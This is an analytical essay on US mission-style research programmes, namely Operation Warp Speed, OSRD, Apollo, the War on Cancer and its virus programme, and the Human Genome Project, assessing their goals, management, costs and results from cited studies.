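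Advance purchase contracts guaranteed companies a buyer. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer took no federal money for development, so it bore the risk of failure, much as a competitor for a prize does. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development as well as a purchase contract, which left taxpayers with most of the risk. Both vaccines worked, so comparing them provides little evidence about which arrangement is better.

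Funding could not prevent every manufacturing delay. One factory waited four to twelve weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week, according to a GAO account reported in FDAnews' *Vaccine Developers Face Challenges in Scaling Up Manufacturing*. The Army Corps of Engineers supervised factory expansions, and by December the government had given priority to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies.

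Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. By the end of January the companies had released a little over 60 million doses, about a fifth of the 300 million target, and Americans had received about 31 million. Deliveries passed the target around the end of April, about three months late. Regulators authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in February 2021 and Novavax's in 2022, but the other two never reached the American public.

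Warp Speed failed its own published test because it missed the number and date it had set. Hardly anyone considers it a failure, and rightly so, because the goal was sensible even though the number and date were bad forecasts. The mumps vaccine, usually cited as the previous record for speed, took about four years to develop in the 1960s.

A more serious complaint is that the goal was too narrow. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, Gross and Sampat (2023) call the vaccine effort largely successful but point out that nothing similar existed for tests, treatments or safety in schools. Apart from any research that the pandemic displaced, scientists crowded into some Covid questions and left others uncovered. Gross and Sampat would have preferred a single body looking across all the problems, as OSRD did. They concede that OSRD mostly served the military, whereas a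 pandemic agency would have to serve hospitals, schools and households in a divided country.

### What the vaccine makers already had

Warp Speed came late in the vaccines' history. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health had settled on a design by 13 January 2020, days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. They gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March, two months before Trump announced the program. They could move this quickly because other people had already solved two hard problems.

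Cells use mRNA as instructions for making proteins, so in principle a doctor can inject the mRNA for a viral protein and let the body make that protein. In early experiments, however, injected mRNA provoked inflammation and produced little protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed that slightly altering one of the mRNA's building blocks largely prevented the inflammation. They later found that a similar change increased the amount of protein. Meanwhile, other researchers had developed, mostly for other kinds of drug, the tiny fatty particles that carry RNA into cells.

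The other problem was the spike protein, which changes shape as the virus uses it to enter cells. Antibodies that recognise the earlier shape are usually best at blocking infection, but a spike on its own tends to spring into the later one. Barney Graham of the National Institutes of Health, Jason McLellan and their colleagues had dealt with a similar difficulty in a virus that infects infants' lungs. They then studied the coronavirus that causes MERS, and by 2017 they had shown that replacing two of the spike's amino acids with proline, a rigid one, held it in the earlier shape. The same change worked on the new virus, and both Moderna and Pfizer used it.

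This history supports Nelson's argument that nobody can predict where basic research will be useful, but it does not clearly favour investigator-initiated research. Peer reviewers were slow to see the promise of mRNA. Karikó struggled for years to win grants, and her university demoted her. Graham's laboratory belonged to a vaccine centre that President Clinton had announced in 1997, along with a goal of producing an HIV vaccine within ten years. The goal was not met, but the centre helped to make a Covid vaccine possible.

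Warp Speed was responsible for large trials, factories and hundreds of millions of doses, which were probably worth many times what they cost, but not for the vaccine designs. The same programme launched in 2000, with the same money, would probably have had to rely on older and slower kinds of vaccine.

### Did the spending make the country richer?

Politicians often promise that a mission will pay for itself through new industries. Economists have tested this claim for the wartime research effort and the space race, and reached rather different answers.

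OSRD spent $536 million on well over 2,000 contracts, for radar, penicillin, malaria drugs and much else besides the bomb. This was a large and sudden change, because before the war the government had paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-Started* (2023) uses data on every invention that OSRD funded to compare the places and technologies that received more of its support with those that received less. Technology clusters grew where the money had gone, with more patenting, high-tech start-ups and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention overall also shifted towards the fields that OSRD had supported.

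OSRD's effect is hard to isolate because it chose places that were already strong. Ten states received about 90 per cent of its spending, and it put its main radar laboratory at MIT partly because MIT had microwave experts. Comparing the same places before and after the war reduces this problem, but some of them might have grown faster anyway. Military and other agencies also kept funding research after 1945, so the growth up to the 1970s need not all come from five years of OSRD contracts. OSRD as a whole was also not a mission in the strict sense, since it worked on dozens of problems with no single end point. The study is therefore better evidence for funding a large burst of applied research than for choosing one goal.

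Kantor and Whalley faced a similar problem with Apollo, because NASA hired firms that were already good at the work and might have grown anyway. They measured how closely American patents from before 1958 resembled the Soviet space technology described in declassified CIA reports. They used this measure to identify which industries in which counties were suited to space work, without relying on NASA's choices. They then followed 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992 and tested whether the two main space industries, transport equipment and electronics, grew faster in the well-suited counties once the space race began.

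In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor put the space firms' extra growth in employment, capital and the value of output at 35 to 50 per cent. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The space firms grew without becoming much more productive, and the results looked no better in the late 1980s than in the 1960s.

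The published version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) describes the economic effects as "only modest". It estimates that each dollar NASA spent raised local output by about 30 cents, whereas Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, gives 60 to 80 cents as typical for government spending. The 2023 working paper had put the figure at $1.60, about the same as ordinary government spending by the estimates it cited. This fivefold drop between versions is a good reason not to rely heavily on either number. Neither version found signs of technology spreading to nearby firms, which matters more for the argument about missions than the size of the spending effect.

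The method could still miss some important benefits. It covers manufacturing and leaves out NASA's spending at universities and in its own centres. Because it compares two groups of counties, it also cannot detect benefits that both groups shared. For example, NASA was a major early customer for microchips, and its orders may have made chips cheaper for every company in America. *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier* (2025) instead follows ideas through patent citations, and reports that the aerospace sector raised innovation and growth, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. That result is also inconclusive because it depends on an economic model to convert citations into growth.

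Kantor argues that Apollo's spillovers were weak because it mostly sped up existing ideas and added little basic knowledge. This is plausible, but most of OSRD's work was applied too, and its effects seem to have lasted for decades. Who did the work may explain part of the difference. OSRD built large laboratories at universities, which went on training scientists after the war, while universities accounted for only 1.7 per cent of the workforce on NASA's programmes in 1965. The two studies also measure different things, and a region can produce many more patents without its factories becoming more productive.

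Neither study compares a mission with spending the same money on ordinary research grants, so neither answers the critics' question about what the country gave up. Whalley advises judging a mission by how much people value completing it, which seems right. That value is fairly easy to judge for Warp Speed, because each month without a vaccine meant many more deaths. For Apollo, it depends on how much it was worth to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, which manufacturing data can't show.

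### What the three programmes had in common

All three programmes had a single buyer, and Mowery and colleagues argued for this reason that climate policy should not copy the first two. Money alone does not make up for the lack of a single buyer. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American energy technology programmes averaged about $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980, in 2008 prices, the same as Apollo. (Mowery and colleagues give a higher figure for energy.) The energy programmes produced nothing comparable, partly because private customers had to be persuaded to adopt the results. Warp Speed fits the single-buyer condition less well than the other two because, although it had one buyer, it had hundreds of millions of users who could each refuse the vaccine.

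The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed also had endpoints that anyone could recognise: a bomb exploded, an astronaut returned to Earth, and a regulator authorised a vaccine. The energy programmes, by contrast, had to make energy supplies more diverse, commercially viable and cleaner, and progress on one of these goals could set back another.

The science was mature enough for the managers to list the possible routes at the start. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes this as having a clear "how" as well as a clear "what". Mature science matters more when a programme is urgent, because a programme in a hurry tends to use what already exists. OSRD's malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds and helped to produce chloroquine, which came too late for the fighting but became a very important drug after the war. The army relied instead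 on atabrine, a pre-war drug, once researchers had shown that it was safe.

Finally, all three programmes had money for duplication, including five ways to make bomb fuel, six vaccines and spare Moon rockets. But duplication can also discourage investment. OSRD backed both the growing of natural penicillin from mould and an attempt to make a synthetic version. According to Gross and Sampat, some firms may have hesitated to build plants for the natural drug because a synthetic one would have made the plants worthless. The synthetic effort failed, while production of the natural drug rose from enough for about 40 patients a month in 1942 to enough for some 650,000 a month in June 1945.

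The Soviet Union's attempt to land on the Moon met most of these conditions and still failed. It relied on the same physics and had the same clear end point and a single government customer. But the Soviet government committed to a landing three years after Kennedy did, spent less, and divided the work between rival design bureaus. Its engineers never built a stand to test all thirty first-stage engines of the N1 rocket together, so they had to find the faults in flight. All four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed.

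## The US War on Cancer and its virus programme

In December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which greatly expanded what Americans came to call the War on Cancer. Its supporters often cited the Moon landing, and some hoped for a cure by the country's bicentenary in 1976. But Apollo's engineers already understood the physics they needed, whereas nobody in 1971 could explain how a normal cell becomes cancerous. The War on Cancer is therefore a good test of what a mission can do when the basic science is missing.

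### The campaign for a cancer law

Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist, had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s. Rettig's *Cancer Crusade* (1977) describes how she and a few powerful allies in Congress kept the NIH's budget growing quickly for about ten years, until growth slowed in fiscal 1968. Lasker wanted rapid growth to resume, above all for cancer research. In December 1969 her allies took out full-page newspaper advertisements telling Nixon that he could cure the disease. In April 1970 Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas persuaded the Senate to set up a panel of consultants. Lasker largely chose its members, and the financier Benno Schmidt chaired it.

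The panel issued its report that December. It recommended raising the budget of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of the NIH that pays for cancer research, from about $230 million to at least $800 million by fiscal 1976. It also recommended a national plan and a new agency, independent of the NIH, whose legal purpose would be "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time". Nobody could have checked whether the agency had achieved this, because doctors distinguish about a hundred kinds of cancer and the phrase doesn't specify how many of them a country would have to cure, or how reliably.

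The proposal for a new agency divided the campaigners from the scientists. Carl Baker, the NCI's director, had complained that the layers of officials above him were slow to approve contracts and senior appointments. Scientific directors from the other NIH institutes also had a say in promoting his staff. They looked for published papers, and staff who spent their time managing contracts didn't write many. The panel used these complaints to argue for complete independence, which somewhat surprised the NIH's leaders, who saw the complaints as routine friction.

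Most biomedical scientists opposed the new agency. Like Nelson, they expected many of the advances to come from unrelated research. The medical committee that advised Vannevar Bush in 1945 had taken the same view, writing that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive".

The public supported the campaigners. In April 1971 the advice columnist Ann Landers asked her readers to write to their senators, and hundreds of thousands did. In July the Senate voted 79 to 1 for a cancer agency that would have been independent in practice, though not in name. Paul Rogers, who chaired the House health subcommittee, then held four weeks of hearings and produced a bill that kept the NCI inside the NIH. The House passed it 350 to 5, and the final law kept that arrangement.

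The scientists had won only part of the argument. Under the Act, the president appoints the NCI's director, and the institute sends its budget request directly to the White House. NIH leaders can comment on the request but cannot change it. The Act also created a three-member President's Cancer Panel, with Schmidt as its first chairman, and an advisory board with wider powers than the old one. By May 1972 Schmidt had removed Baker on the board's behalf and replaced him with Frank Rauscher, a virologist.

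Congress increased the NCI's appropriation from $233 million in fiscal 1971 to $762 million in 1976, a little short of what the panel had asked for. The seven-volume national plan, to which about 250 scientists on forty panels contributed, mattered less. Managers found it useful for explaining the programme to Congress, but according to Rettig they made little use of it in day-to-day management.

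### From grants to contracts

The NCI had begun buying research by contract well before the Act. Its chemotherapy programme, which started in 1955, tested chemicals on a huge scale to find drugs. At first, outside scientists reviewed the contracts, but many had links to the proposals they reviewed, so the institute abolished the outside panels and left the decisions to its own staff. Kenneth Endicott, who directed the NCI through most of the 1960s, then set up similar programmes for viruses and for chemicals that cause cancer.

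Lasker wanted directed research too, but she didn't want Endicott's staff to control it alone. In 1965 she persuaded a Senate committee to demand that the NCI's advisory council approve every contract. A government-appointed committee under Jack Ruina, who knew defence contracting well, sided with Endicott. It concluded that contracts suited directed research and that, once the council had approved a programme, a single manager should be fully responsible for carrying it out.

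Mazzucato wants mission managers to have much the same freedom so that they can move money quickly. At the NCI, however, removing the outside reviewers also removed most of the people who could have told a manager that the work was poor.

By fiscal 1971, contracts took $78 million, a third of the NCI's budget. Robin Scheffler, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Cancer History Project that the Act then widened the institute's power to use them. But grants grew even faster, rising from half of the combined total for grants and contracts in 1972 to 55 per cent in 1974, partly because Rauscher wanted to calm the scientists.

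### Why the institute looked for a virus

The largest contract programme set out to find a virus that causes cancer in people and to make a vaccine against it. The idea that a virus could cause cancer was old. Around 1910 Peyton Rous ground up a chicken's tumour, passed it through a filter too fine for bacteria, and used the filtered fluid to give healthy chickens the same cancer.

Baker, in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, recalls that few cancer researchers took much interest in viruses until 1953, when other laboratories confirmed that Ludwik Gross had transmitted leukaemia between mice. Within a few years, virologists had found several more viruses that cause cancer in animals. In 1958 Congress voted an extra $1 million to look for cancer viruses in humans.

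The polio campaign probably did as much as the mouse studies to persuade people. A charity, the March of Dimes, had paid for an aggressive effort that produced a vaccine sooner than most experts had thought possible. This suggested that a big enough budget could speed up discovery, and it also left many trained virologists in need of a new problem. Some human evidence also emerged in the early 1960s, when researchers found what looked like a virus, later called Epstein-Barr, in a lymphoma common among African children. According to *Special Virus Cancer Program*, a news article in *Science* (Wade, 1971), this discovery was the main scientific reason for starting the programme in 1964, with $10 million.

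Scheffler searched the scientific literature and testimony to Congress for the discovery that had convinced everyone that human cancer viruses existed, and couldn't find one. For each prominent supporter there were several prominent sceptics. Scheffler (2019), in *Protecting children*, goes further and describes cancer specialists as still denying that such viruses existed. He compares the programme to a Moonshot "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there".

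Supporters of the virus programme argued that it was urgent. Baker used to tell meetings how many people had died of cancer in the past two, three or four minutes, and he didn't think the country could wait for scientists to agree. These deaths were a good reason to spend more on cancer, but they weren't evidence that a cancer virus existed, and they would have justified an equally large programme on chemicals or diet.

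### Planning a discovery

Baker and Louis Carrese, an industrial sociologist, took the network charts that defence and space managers used to schedule large projects and adapted them to medical research. They called the result the convergence technique. Planners begin with the final objective, in this case a way to prevent cancers caused by viruses. They list the possible approaches, choose which to prioritise, and divide these into steps, with arrows showing which steps depend on others. They then add the research projects each step requires, along with the staff, animals, equipment and money. Baker, Carrese and Rauscher worked out the virus plan in three weeks.

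On a rocket project such a chart is useful because engineers know roughly what each box contains. If an engine is late, the manager can see which tests will slip. In the virus plan, one of the early boxes was the discovery of a human cancer virus, and many of the later ones were pointless without it. The planners left out firm completion dates because they knew the research was too uncertain, but they still prepared for every stage from discovery to mass production at once. Operation Warp Speed also paid for later stages early, but its managers already had the virus and a good idea of which protein to target.

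By fiscal 1972 the programme's annual budget was $49 million. Wade found that its working scientists considered the charts absurd but harmless, and that three branch chiefs held the real power. Each controlled between $6 million and $9 million a year, at least as much as the NIH panel that reviewed virology grants could award.

One of them, Robert Huebner, awarded contracts with the advice of a panel that had nine members when Wade wrote. Five held contracts from Huebner's own part of the programme, worth between $33,000 and $750,000 each. A sixth held one from another branch, and two worked for the NCI. Only the ninth, Wallace Rowe, was independent. Members of such panels told Wade that a vote against a contract required a written explanation, while an abstention counted with the majority. They often received the papers on the morning of the meeting.

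Most of the critics Wade quoted were anonymous, many because they feared losing funds, and academic virologists had their own reasons for disliking contracts. But the list of panel members and their contracts doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

In the second half of 1971 the programme's contractors announced three candidate human cancer viruses. Other researchers in the programme argued that one came from mice and another from cats, and none of the three proved to be a human cancer virus. The most important discovery in the field came from outside the programme. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore separately found reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that lets certain viruses copy their RNA into DNA and insert it among a cell's own genes. The programme was not funding either man at the time, although it had supplied Baltimore with virus.

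The programme then made $4.5 million worth of virus available to laboratories that wanted to study the enzyme. Its officials believed this produced results that would have taken ten years under grants. Some virologists thought grants would have produced slower but sounder work. Either view could be right, but few university laboratories could have made so much virus themselves, and several of the programme's critics admitted that supplying it was valuable.

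### The Zinder committee

In March 1973 the NCI's advisory board asked Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist at Rockefeller University, to lead a review of the programme. His nine-member committee, which included Rowe, reported a year later, and The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* set out the findings. In fiscal 1972 the programme had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, averaging about $320,000 each. The NCI's other virology grants came to $7 million for 100 projects, an average of $70,000 each. The programme therefore dominated virology funding at the NCI but supported only a small fraction of the scientists in the field.

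The committee confirmed much of what Wade had reported. Contract reviewers generally held generous contracts themselves, and new reviewers tended to acquire them. Until June 1973, contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, and the committee blamed this for some of the poor research. It concluded that the programme's aims had become vaguer as its budget grew, until the programme was "an end in itself, its existence justifying its further existence". Ergas later noticed the same tendency in French technology agencies.

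The committee thought viruses probably caused some human cancers, supported the level of spending, and wanted the programme to keep supplying standard viruses, cells and animals. It objected on scientific grounds to the comparison with polio, because nobody understood cancer well enough to start designing vaccines. It recommended ending every contract over the next three years and letting all scientists compete for the money, with outsiders in the majority on the review groups.

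The programme's officials replied in June 1974, and The Cancer Letter's *National TV Attack on Cancer Program Gets Response From Schmidt* printed much of what they wrote. They pointed out that 1,090 grants across the NIH, worth $58 million, already supported cancer-related virology, so their contracts added to ordinary research rather than replacing it. The 131 contracts employed 2,290 people, about 600 of them professionals, who had produced 1,183 publications in a year. Fourteen reviewers rated each proposal by secret ballot. The officials also said the law required them to use contracts, because Congress had told them to pursue a particular goal.

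The officials were right that the $7 million figure gave too narrow a picture of virology funding. But the number of publications proves little without some idea of their quality, and a secret ballot doesn't help much if most of the voters depend on the same programme for money. The published reply did not deny that reviewers held contracts, but it promised a new review committee of sixty scientists, with outsiders making up more than half of those at any meeting. By June 1975 the advisory board's monitors were broadly satisfied with the changes.

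Zinder's committee also said it was "quite sure" that open competition among more laboratories would have achieved much more for the same money. One of Wade's sources thought grants could have funded the work at a tenth to a sixth of the cost. Neither offered a measurement, and nobody could have run the comparison, but the conflicts of interest were reason enough to reform the programme.

### What the programme produced

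The NCI closed the programme in 1978 without having found a human cancer virus or developed a vaccine. An article on the history site Bunk puts the total cost at more than $6 billion. Given the programme's annual spending in the early 1970s, that figure must be in roughly today's dollars.

By then cancer research had changed direction. Rous's chicken virus carries a gene that makes cells cancerous. In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and a colleague reported a close relative of that gene in the DNA of healthy birds. The virus had evidently picked the gene up from a cell. So normal cells carry genes that, if damaged or activated, can cause cancer without a virus. Biologists call the cancer-causing versions oncogenes.

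Huebner and George Todaro, another of the branch chiefs, had been partly right in 1969 when they proposed that cells inherit cancer genes which radiation or chemicals can switch on, but they thought ancient viruses had put the genes there. Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, argue that the programme led directly to the overthrow of its main assumption. Its planners had built a national network of laboratories to study tumour viruses, but the laboratories kept making their most interesting findings about the cell. Scheffler told Medical Xpress (2019) that the programme, having failed to find the virus it was looking for, "invented a new idea of how cancer is caused".

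Scientists working on grants, not the programme, made some of the decisive discoveries, including reverse transcriptase. But the programme made tumour viruses plentiful, and they were the best tool anybody had for finding a few cancer genes among many thousands of others. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told the NCI in 1982 that the public was wrong to think the programme had failed. Some patients eventually benefited too. The drug imatinib, which American regulators approved in 2001, blocks the product of a gene that researchers first identified in a mouse leukaemia virus. It turned one rare leukaemia from a usually fatal disease into one that most patients live with.

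The money also helped build molecular biology more generally. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* links the growth of animal virus research to Paul Berg's early work on joining DNA from different sources, which began with a monkey virus that causes tumours. Berg sent his 1970 proposal to the American Cancer Society, a charity, so the federal programme deserves only part of the credit.

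The claim that the programme helped AIDS research is plausible but less well documented. HIV is a retrovirus, a type of virus that uses reverse transcriptase, and virologists knew how to grow and detect such viruses largely because of cancer research. Baker quotes Anthony Fauci, who led American AIDS research for decades, as tracing much of what scientists know about AIDS to earlier work on viruses and cancer. But Baker had planned the programme and was defending it. Abir-Am (2020), reviewing Robin W. Scheffler's *A Contagious Cause*, finds the book's claims about AIDS and the Human Genome Project "alluded to rather than developed". She adds that the virus programme's money came at the expense of other approaches, such as clinical research and the search for environmental causes.

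Some viruses do cause human cancers, as the programme's founders believed. Medical Xpress attributes about one case in six to viruses, though the usual estimates are that high only when they include a stomach bacterium. The main cancer-causing viruses are hepatitis B and C and the human papillomaviruses, which behave quite differently from the mouse leukaemia viruses that inspired the programme. Vaccines against hepatitis B and papillomaviruses now prevent many liver and cervical cancers.

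The NCI had a chance to take the hepatitis B vaccine more seriously in 1978, when its director asked a group of eminent scientists to review the field. Scheffler recounts that Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, argued there for a vaccine. Baltimore objected that nobody understood how the virus caused cancer, and Blumberg answered that doctors had often made vaccines without knowing such things. Baltimore then said, in Scheffler's paraphrase, that preventing every liver cancer in Africa would not satisfy the institute's mandate to deal with cancer in the United States. The group's understanding of the goal made one of the best cancer vaccines found so far look irrelevant.

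### Did basic science pay for the war?

In 1974 NBC broadcast a programme in which several leading biologists attacked the War on Cancer. Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria, both Nobel laureates, charged that its money was coming from basic research. Kornberg said that the government had cut back or abolished some basic research and training programmes to fund it. Sol Spiegelman of Columbia University made the same complaint, although he had recently held an $800,000 contract from the virus programme.

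Schmidt answered that spending on grant-supported research at the NCI had risen from $72 million in 1970 to $217.7 million in 1974. The institute was now spending more on these grants than its entire budget had been in any year before 1971, and $95 million on research contracts. By his figures, the grants' share of the institute's spending had changed little, from 40 per cent in 1970 to 37 per cent in 1974.

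He conceded, however, that other NIH institutes had suffered cuts. He said he couldn't be sure that the cancer programme had caused them, but that it was difficult to prove it hadn't. This was close to Kornberg's complaint, since those institutes funded many of the biologists who did basic research.

According to Rettig's budget table, the NCI's share of NIH research money rose from 20 to 35 per cent between fiscal 1971 and 1976. The budget of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which paid for much of the most basic biology, rose from $160 million to $187 million, but consumer prices rose by about 40 per cent, so it lost roughly a sixth of its real value. The heart institute's budget nearly doubled. The remaining institutes' combined budget rose from $595 million to $882 million, slightly more than inflation.

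Kornberg was therefore right that some basic research had shrunk, but the NIH outside the cancer institute had not shrunk as a whole. It is also uncertain how much of the damage the Act caused. Growth in the NIH's budget had slowed three years before the Act, and Nixon's budget officials were trying to hold down spending on medical research in general. Without a cancer law, Congress might have given some of the money to other biologists or spent it on something else.

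The Act made it harder to balance cancer funding against funding for the rest of medicine. The NCI sent its budget request directly to the White House, so nobody at the NIH could weigh one against the other. Schmidt himself lobbied for the other institutes, with little success.

### The death rate

Americans wanted fewer people to die of cancer, but according to the National Academies' *The Struggle Against Cancer*, the death rate from all cancers combined rose by 0.4 per cent a year from 1973 to 1990. It then fell by 0.5 per cent a year until 1995.

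John Bailar, who had been the NCI's first director of cancer prevention research, thought the war was a failure. In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), he and Elaine Smith argued that the best single measure of progress was the death rate for all cancers, adjusted for the ageing of the population, and that by this measure the country was losing. In *Cancer Undefeated* (1997), Bailar and Heather Gornik found that the rate was 6 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1970, despite a small recent fall, and that new treatments had done disappointingly little to change it. Both papers called for a shift towards prevention.

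Bailar's measure is harsh on research because lung cancer takes decades to develop. Much of the rise in death rates in the 1970s and 1980s came from cigarettes smoked before the Act, and the rates looked considerably better with lung cancer excluded. But he was right to prefer death rates to survival rates. If doctors find a tumour two years earlier and the patient still dies on the same day, survival after diagnosis increases by two years even though the patient has lived no longer.

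According to the American Cancer Society, the US cancer death rate fell by about a third between its peak in 1991 and the early 2020s, which means more than four million fewer deaths than if it had stayed at the peak. The society credits less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

A 2024 analysis by Katrina Goddard of the NCI and her colleagues estimated that screening, treatment and reduced smoking together prevented 5.9 million deaths from five common cancers (breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate) between 1975 and 2020. Reduced smoking accounted for more than half of these, and screening and treatment for roughly a fifth each, although treatment accounted for about three-quarters of the breast cancer deaths prevented. The estimates come from models and leave out childhood leukaemia and some other cancers where drugs made the biggest difference. Still, smoking is so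 far ahead that better data would probably not change the order.

The War on Cancer put relatively little effort into prevention at first. In fiscal 1971 the NCI was spending $31.2 million on virus contracts and $9.7 million on contracts to study cancer-causing chemicals, and Congress hardly discussed chemicals when it debated the Act. The surgeon general had reported in 1964 that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so scientists did not need a new discovery to act on them. In November 1973 the NCI's advisory board passed a resolution asking for publicity about smoking and lung cancer, but according to The Cancer Letter the White House lost or overlooked it. The board adopted the resolution again the following June, attributing 70,000 American deaths a year to cigarettes.

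## The Human Genome Project and the Human Brain Project

The Human Genome Project, which American agencies launched in 1990, set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. Anyone could count how many bases its laboratories had read. This made its progress much easier to track than that of the cancer virus programme, whose planners could not say how close they were to a vaccine because nobody knew whether there was a virus to find. The Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023, set out to simulate a human brain in a computer, but neuroscientists never agreed on how to measure progress towards that.

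### The argument over money

At first, American agencies disagreed about whether to have a genome project. According to The Scientist's *NIH to Fund Genome Grants*, advisers to the NIH's director agreed in October 1986 that the agency should keep funding individual scientists through peer review rather than start a major initiative. Six months later, another committee urged the Department of Energy, which had long studied how radiation damages genes, to lead a sequencing project that would cost about $200 million a year by 1993.

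The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) did most to settle the matter. Its committee wanted $200 million a year in new funding for fifteen years. This would add only 3 per cent to federal spending on biological research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought*. The committee preferred several competing laboratories to a single factory-like centre. It also wanted each part of the project to set numerical goals and aim for methods five to ten times better than existing ones.

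Many biologists doubted that the genome project's money would stay separate from funding for other research. The Scientist's *NAS Report* presented the committee's conclusions alongside a cautionary speech by David Baltimore, the co-discoverer of reverse transcriptase. By 1990 NIH grants had become unusually hard to win. Bernard Davis and his colleagues at Harvard Medical School questioned in *Science* whether the project deserved so much money ahead of untargeted research. Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist in Utah, organised a letter-writing campaign against it.

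Their fear was reasonable, since Congress can always fund a new programme by giving less to existing ones. But the Human Genome Project remained small compared with the rest of biology. In 2003, the project's final year, the NIH spent about $370 million on it, or 1.4 per cent of an agency budget that had doubled in five years. By contrast, the War on Cancer had raised the cancer institute's share of NIH research money by fifteen percentage points.

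### Counting bases

The methods scientists had in 1990 could read the human genome, but they were too slow and expensive to use on all three billion bases. The project's managers therefore spent the early years making sequencing cheaper and mapping the positions of known landmarks along the chromosomes. They published plans in 1990, 1993 and 1998, each with numerical targets. In 2003 Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, and two colleagues compared the main targets with the results.

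| Part of the project | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic map, based on which markers people tend to inherit together | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers by 1994 |
| Physical map, based on distances along the DNA | 30,000 landmarks | 52,000 landmarks by 1998 |
| Sequencing capacity | 500 million bases a year, at under 25 cents each | Over 1,400 million a year, at under 9 cents each, by 2002 |
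| Finished human sequence | 95 per cent of the part containing most genes | 99 per cent by April 2003 |

The managers set some of these targets late, when they knew more about what they could achieve, so the table makes their forecasting look better than it was.

The last two rows depend on a common unit, the finished base, which had to come from sequence with no more than one error in 10,000 bases. This unit let anyone check whether the project was on schedule. In April 1996 the NIH began a trial of large-scale sequencing at six centres, with $60 million over three years. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) gives the expected output as about 3 per cent of human DNA in the first two years. At that rate, sequencing the whole genome would have taken about 67 years, but the project's deadline was 2005.

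*New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, 1998) then brought the deadline forward to the end of 2003. The NIH's genome institute, NHGRI, calculated that the project would need to reach a capacity of at least 500 million finished bases a year.

The unit also let managers compare how many bases each centre delivered and at what cost. Managers had centres check samples of one another's work as well. In 1999 the NIH moved most of its sequencing money to three of the six trial centres. The cancer virus programme had no similar measure for checking contractors' accounts of their own work.

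### The race with Celera

In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced that a new company would sequence the human genome in three years. The public laboratories were cutting the genome into large pieces, working out where each piece belonged and sequencing the pieces one at a time. Venter's company, soon named Celera, planned to break the whole genome into fragments at once, sequence them and have a computer reassemble them from their overlaps. This method was faster, but the computer could misplace fragments from repeated sequences because they might fit in several places.

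The public project's 1998 plan, published five months later, set both the earlier deadline and a new intermediate target. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Five-Year Research Goals of the U.S. Human Genome Project* describes this target as a "working draft" covering at least 90 per cent of the genome by the end of 2001. The managers soon moved the draft's deadline up to spring 2000. The timing suggests that they were responding to Celera. A draft base costs less to produce than a finished one, so the competition led the project to count draft bases instead of finished ones for a while.

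The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. The public project's draft still had about 150,000 gaps, and its laboratories spent the next three years closing nearly all of them.

The public project posted new data daily for anyone to use, including Celera, which charged for its own data and restricted what customers could do with them. Celera probably made the sequence arrive sooner, but its restrictions made part of it less useful. The economist Heidi Williams compared the genes Celera had sequenced first with those the public project had sequenced first, and found in 2013 that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

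In April 2003 the Human Genome Project announced that it had finished, two years ahead of the original deadline. It had sequenced about 92 per cent of the genome. The rest was mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not piece together. A separate group published them only in 2022, using machines that read much longer fragments. Although the 2003 sequence was incomplete, the managers had said beforehand which part they would finish and how accurately, so outsiders could tell that they had met their target.

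### What the sequence was worth

The Human Genome Project cost roughly $3 billion in 1991 dollars over 13 years, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. Besides the human sequence, the money paid for better machines, the genomes of yeast and other organisms, and research on ethics.

The best-known estimate of the financial return comes from Battelle, a research contractor. It calculated in 2011 that $3.8 billion of federal spending had produced $796 billion of economic activity, or $141 for every inflation-adjusted dollar the project had received. The foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sold sequencing machines, paid for the study. Battelle credited the project with the activity of the whole genomics industry, some of which would surely have existed anyway, so the estimate is better evidence of the industry's size than of the project's return.

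The scientific return from the Human Genome Project is easier to see. Humans turned out to have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, where many biologists had expected 100,000. Every laboratory gained a reference genome to compare patients' DNA with. The cost of sequencing one person's genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in the mid-2010s, though most of that fall came from new kinds of sequencing machine introduced after the project ended.

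Medicine changed more slowly. President Clinton predicted in 2000 that the sequence would revolutionise the treatment of most diseases. If that had been the official goal, the project would have fallen far short of it.

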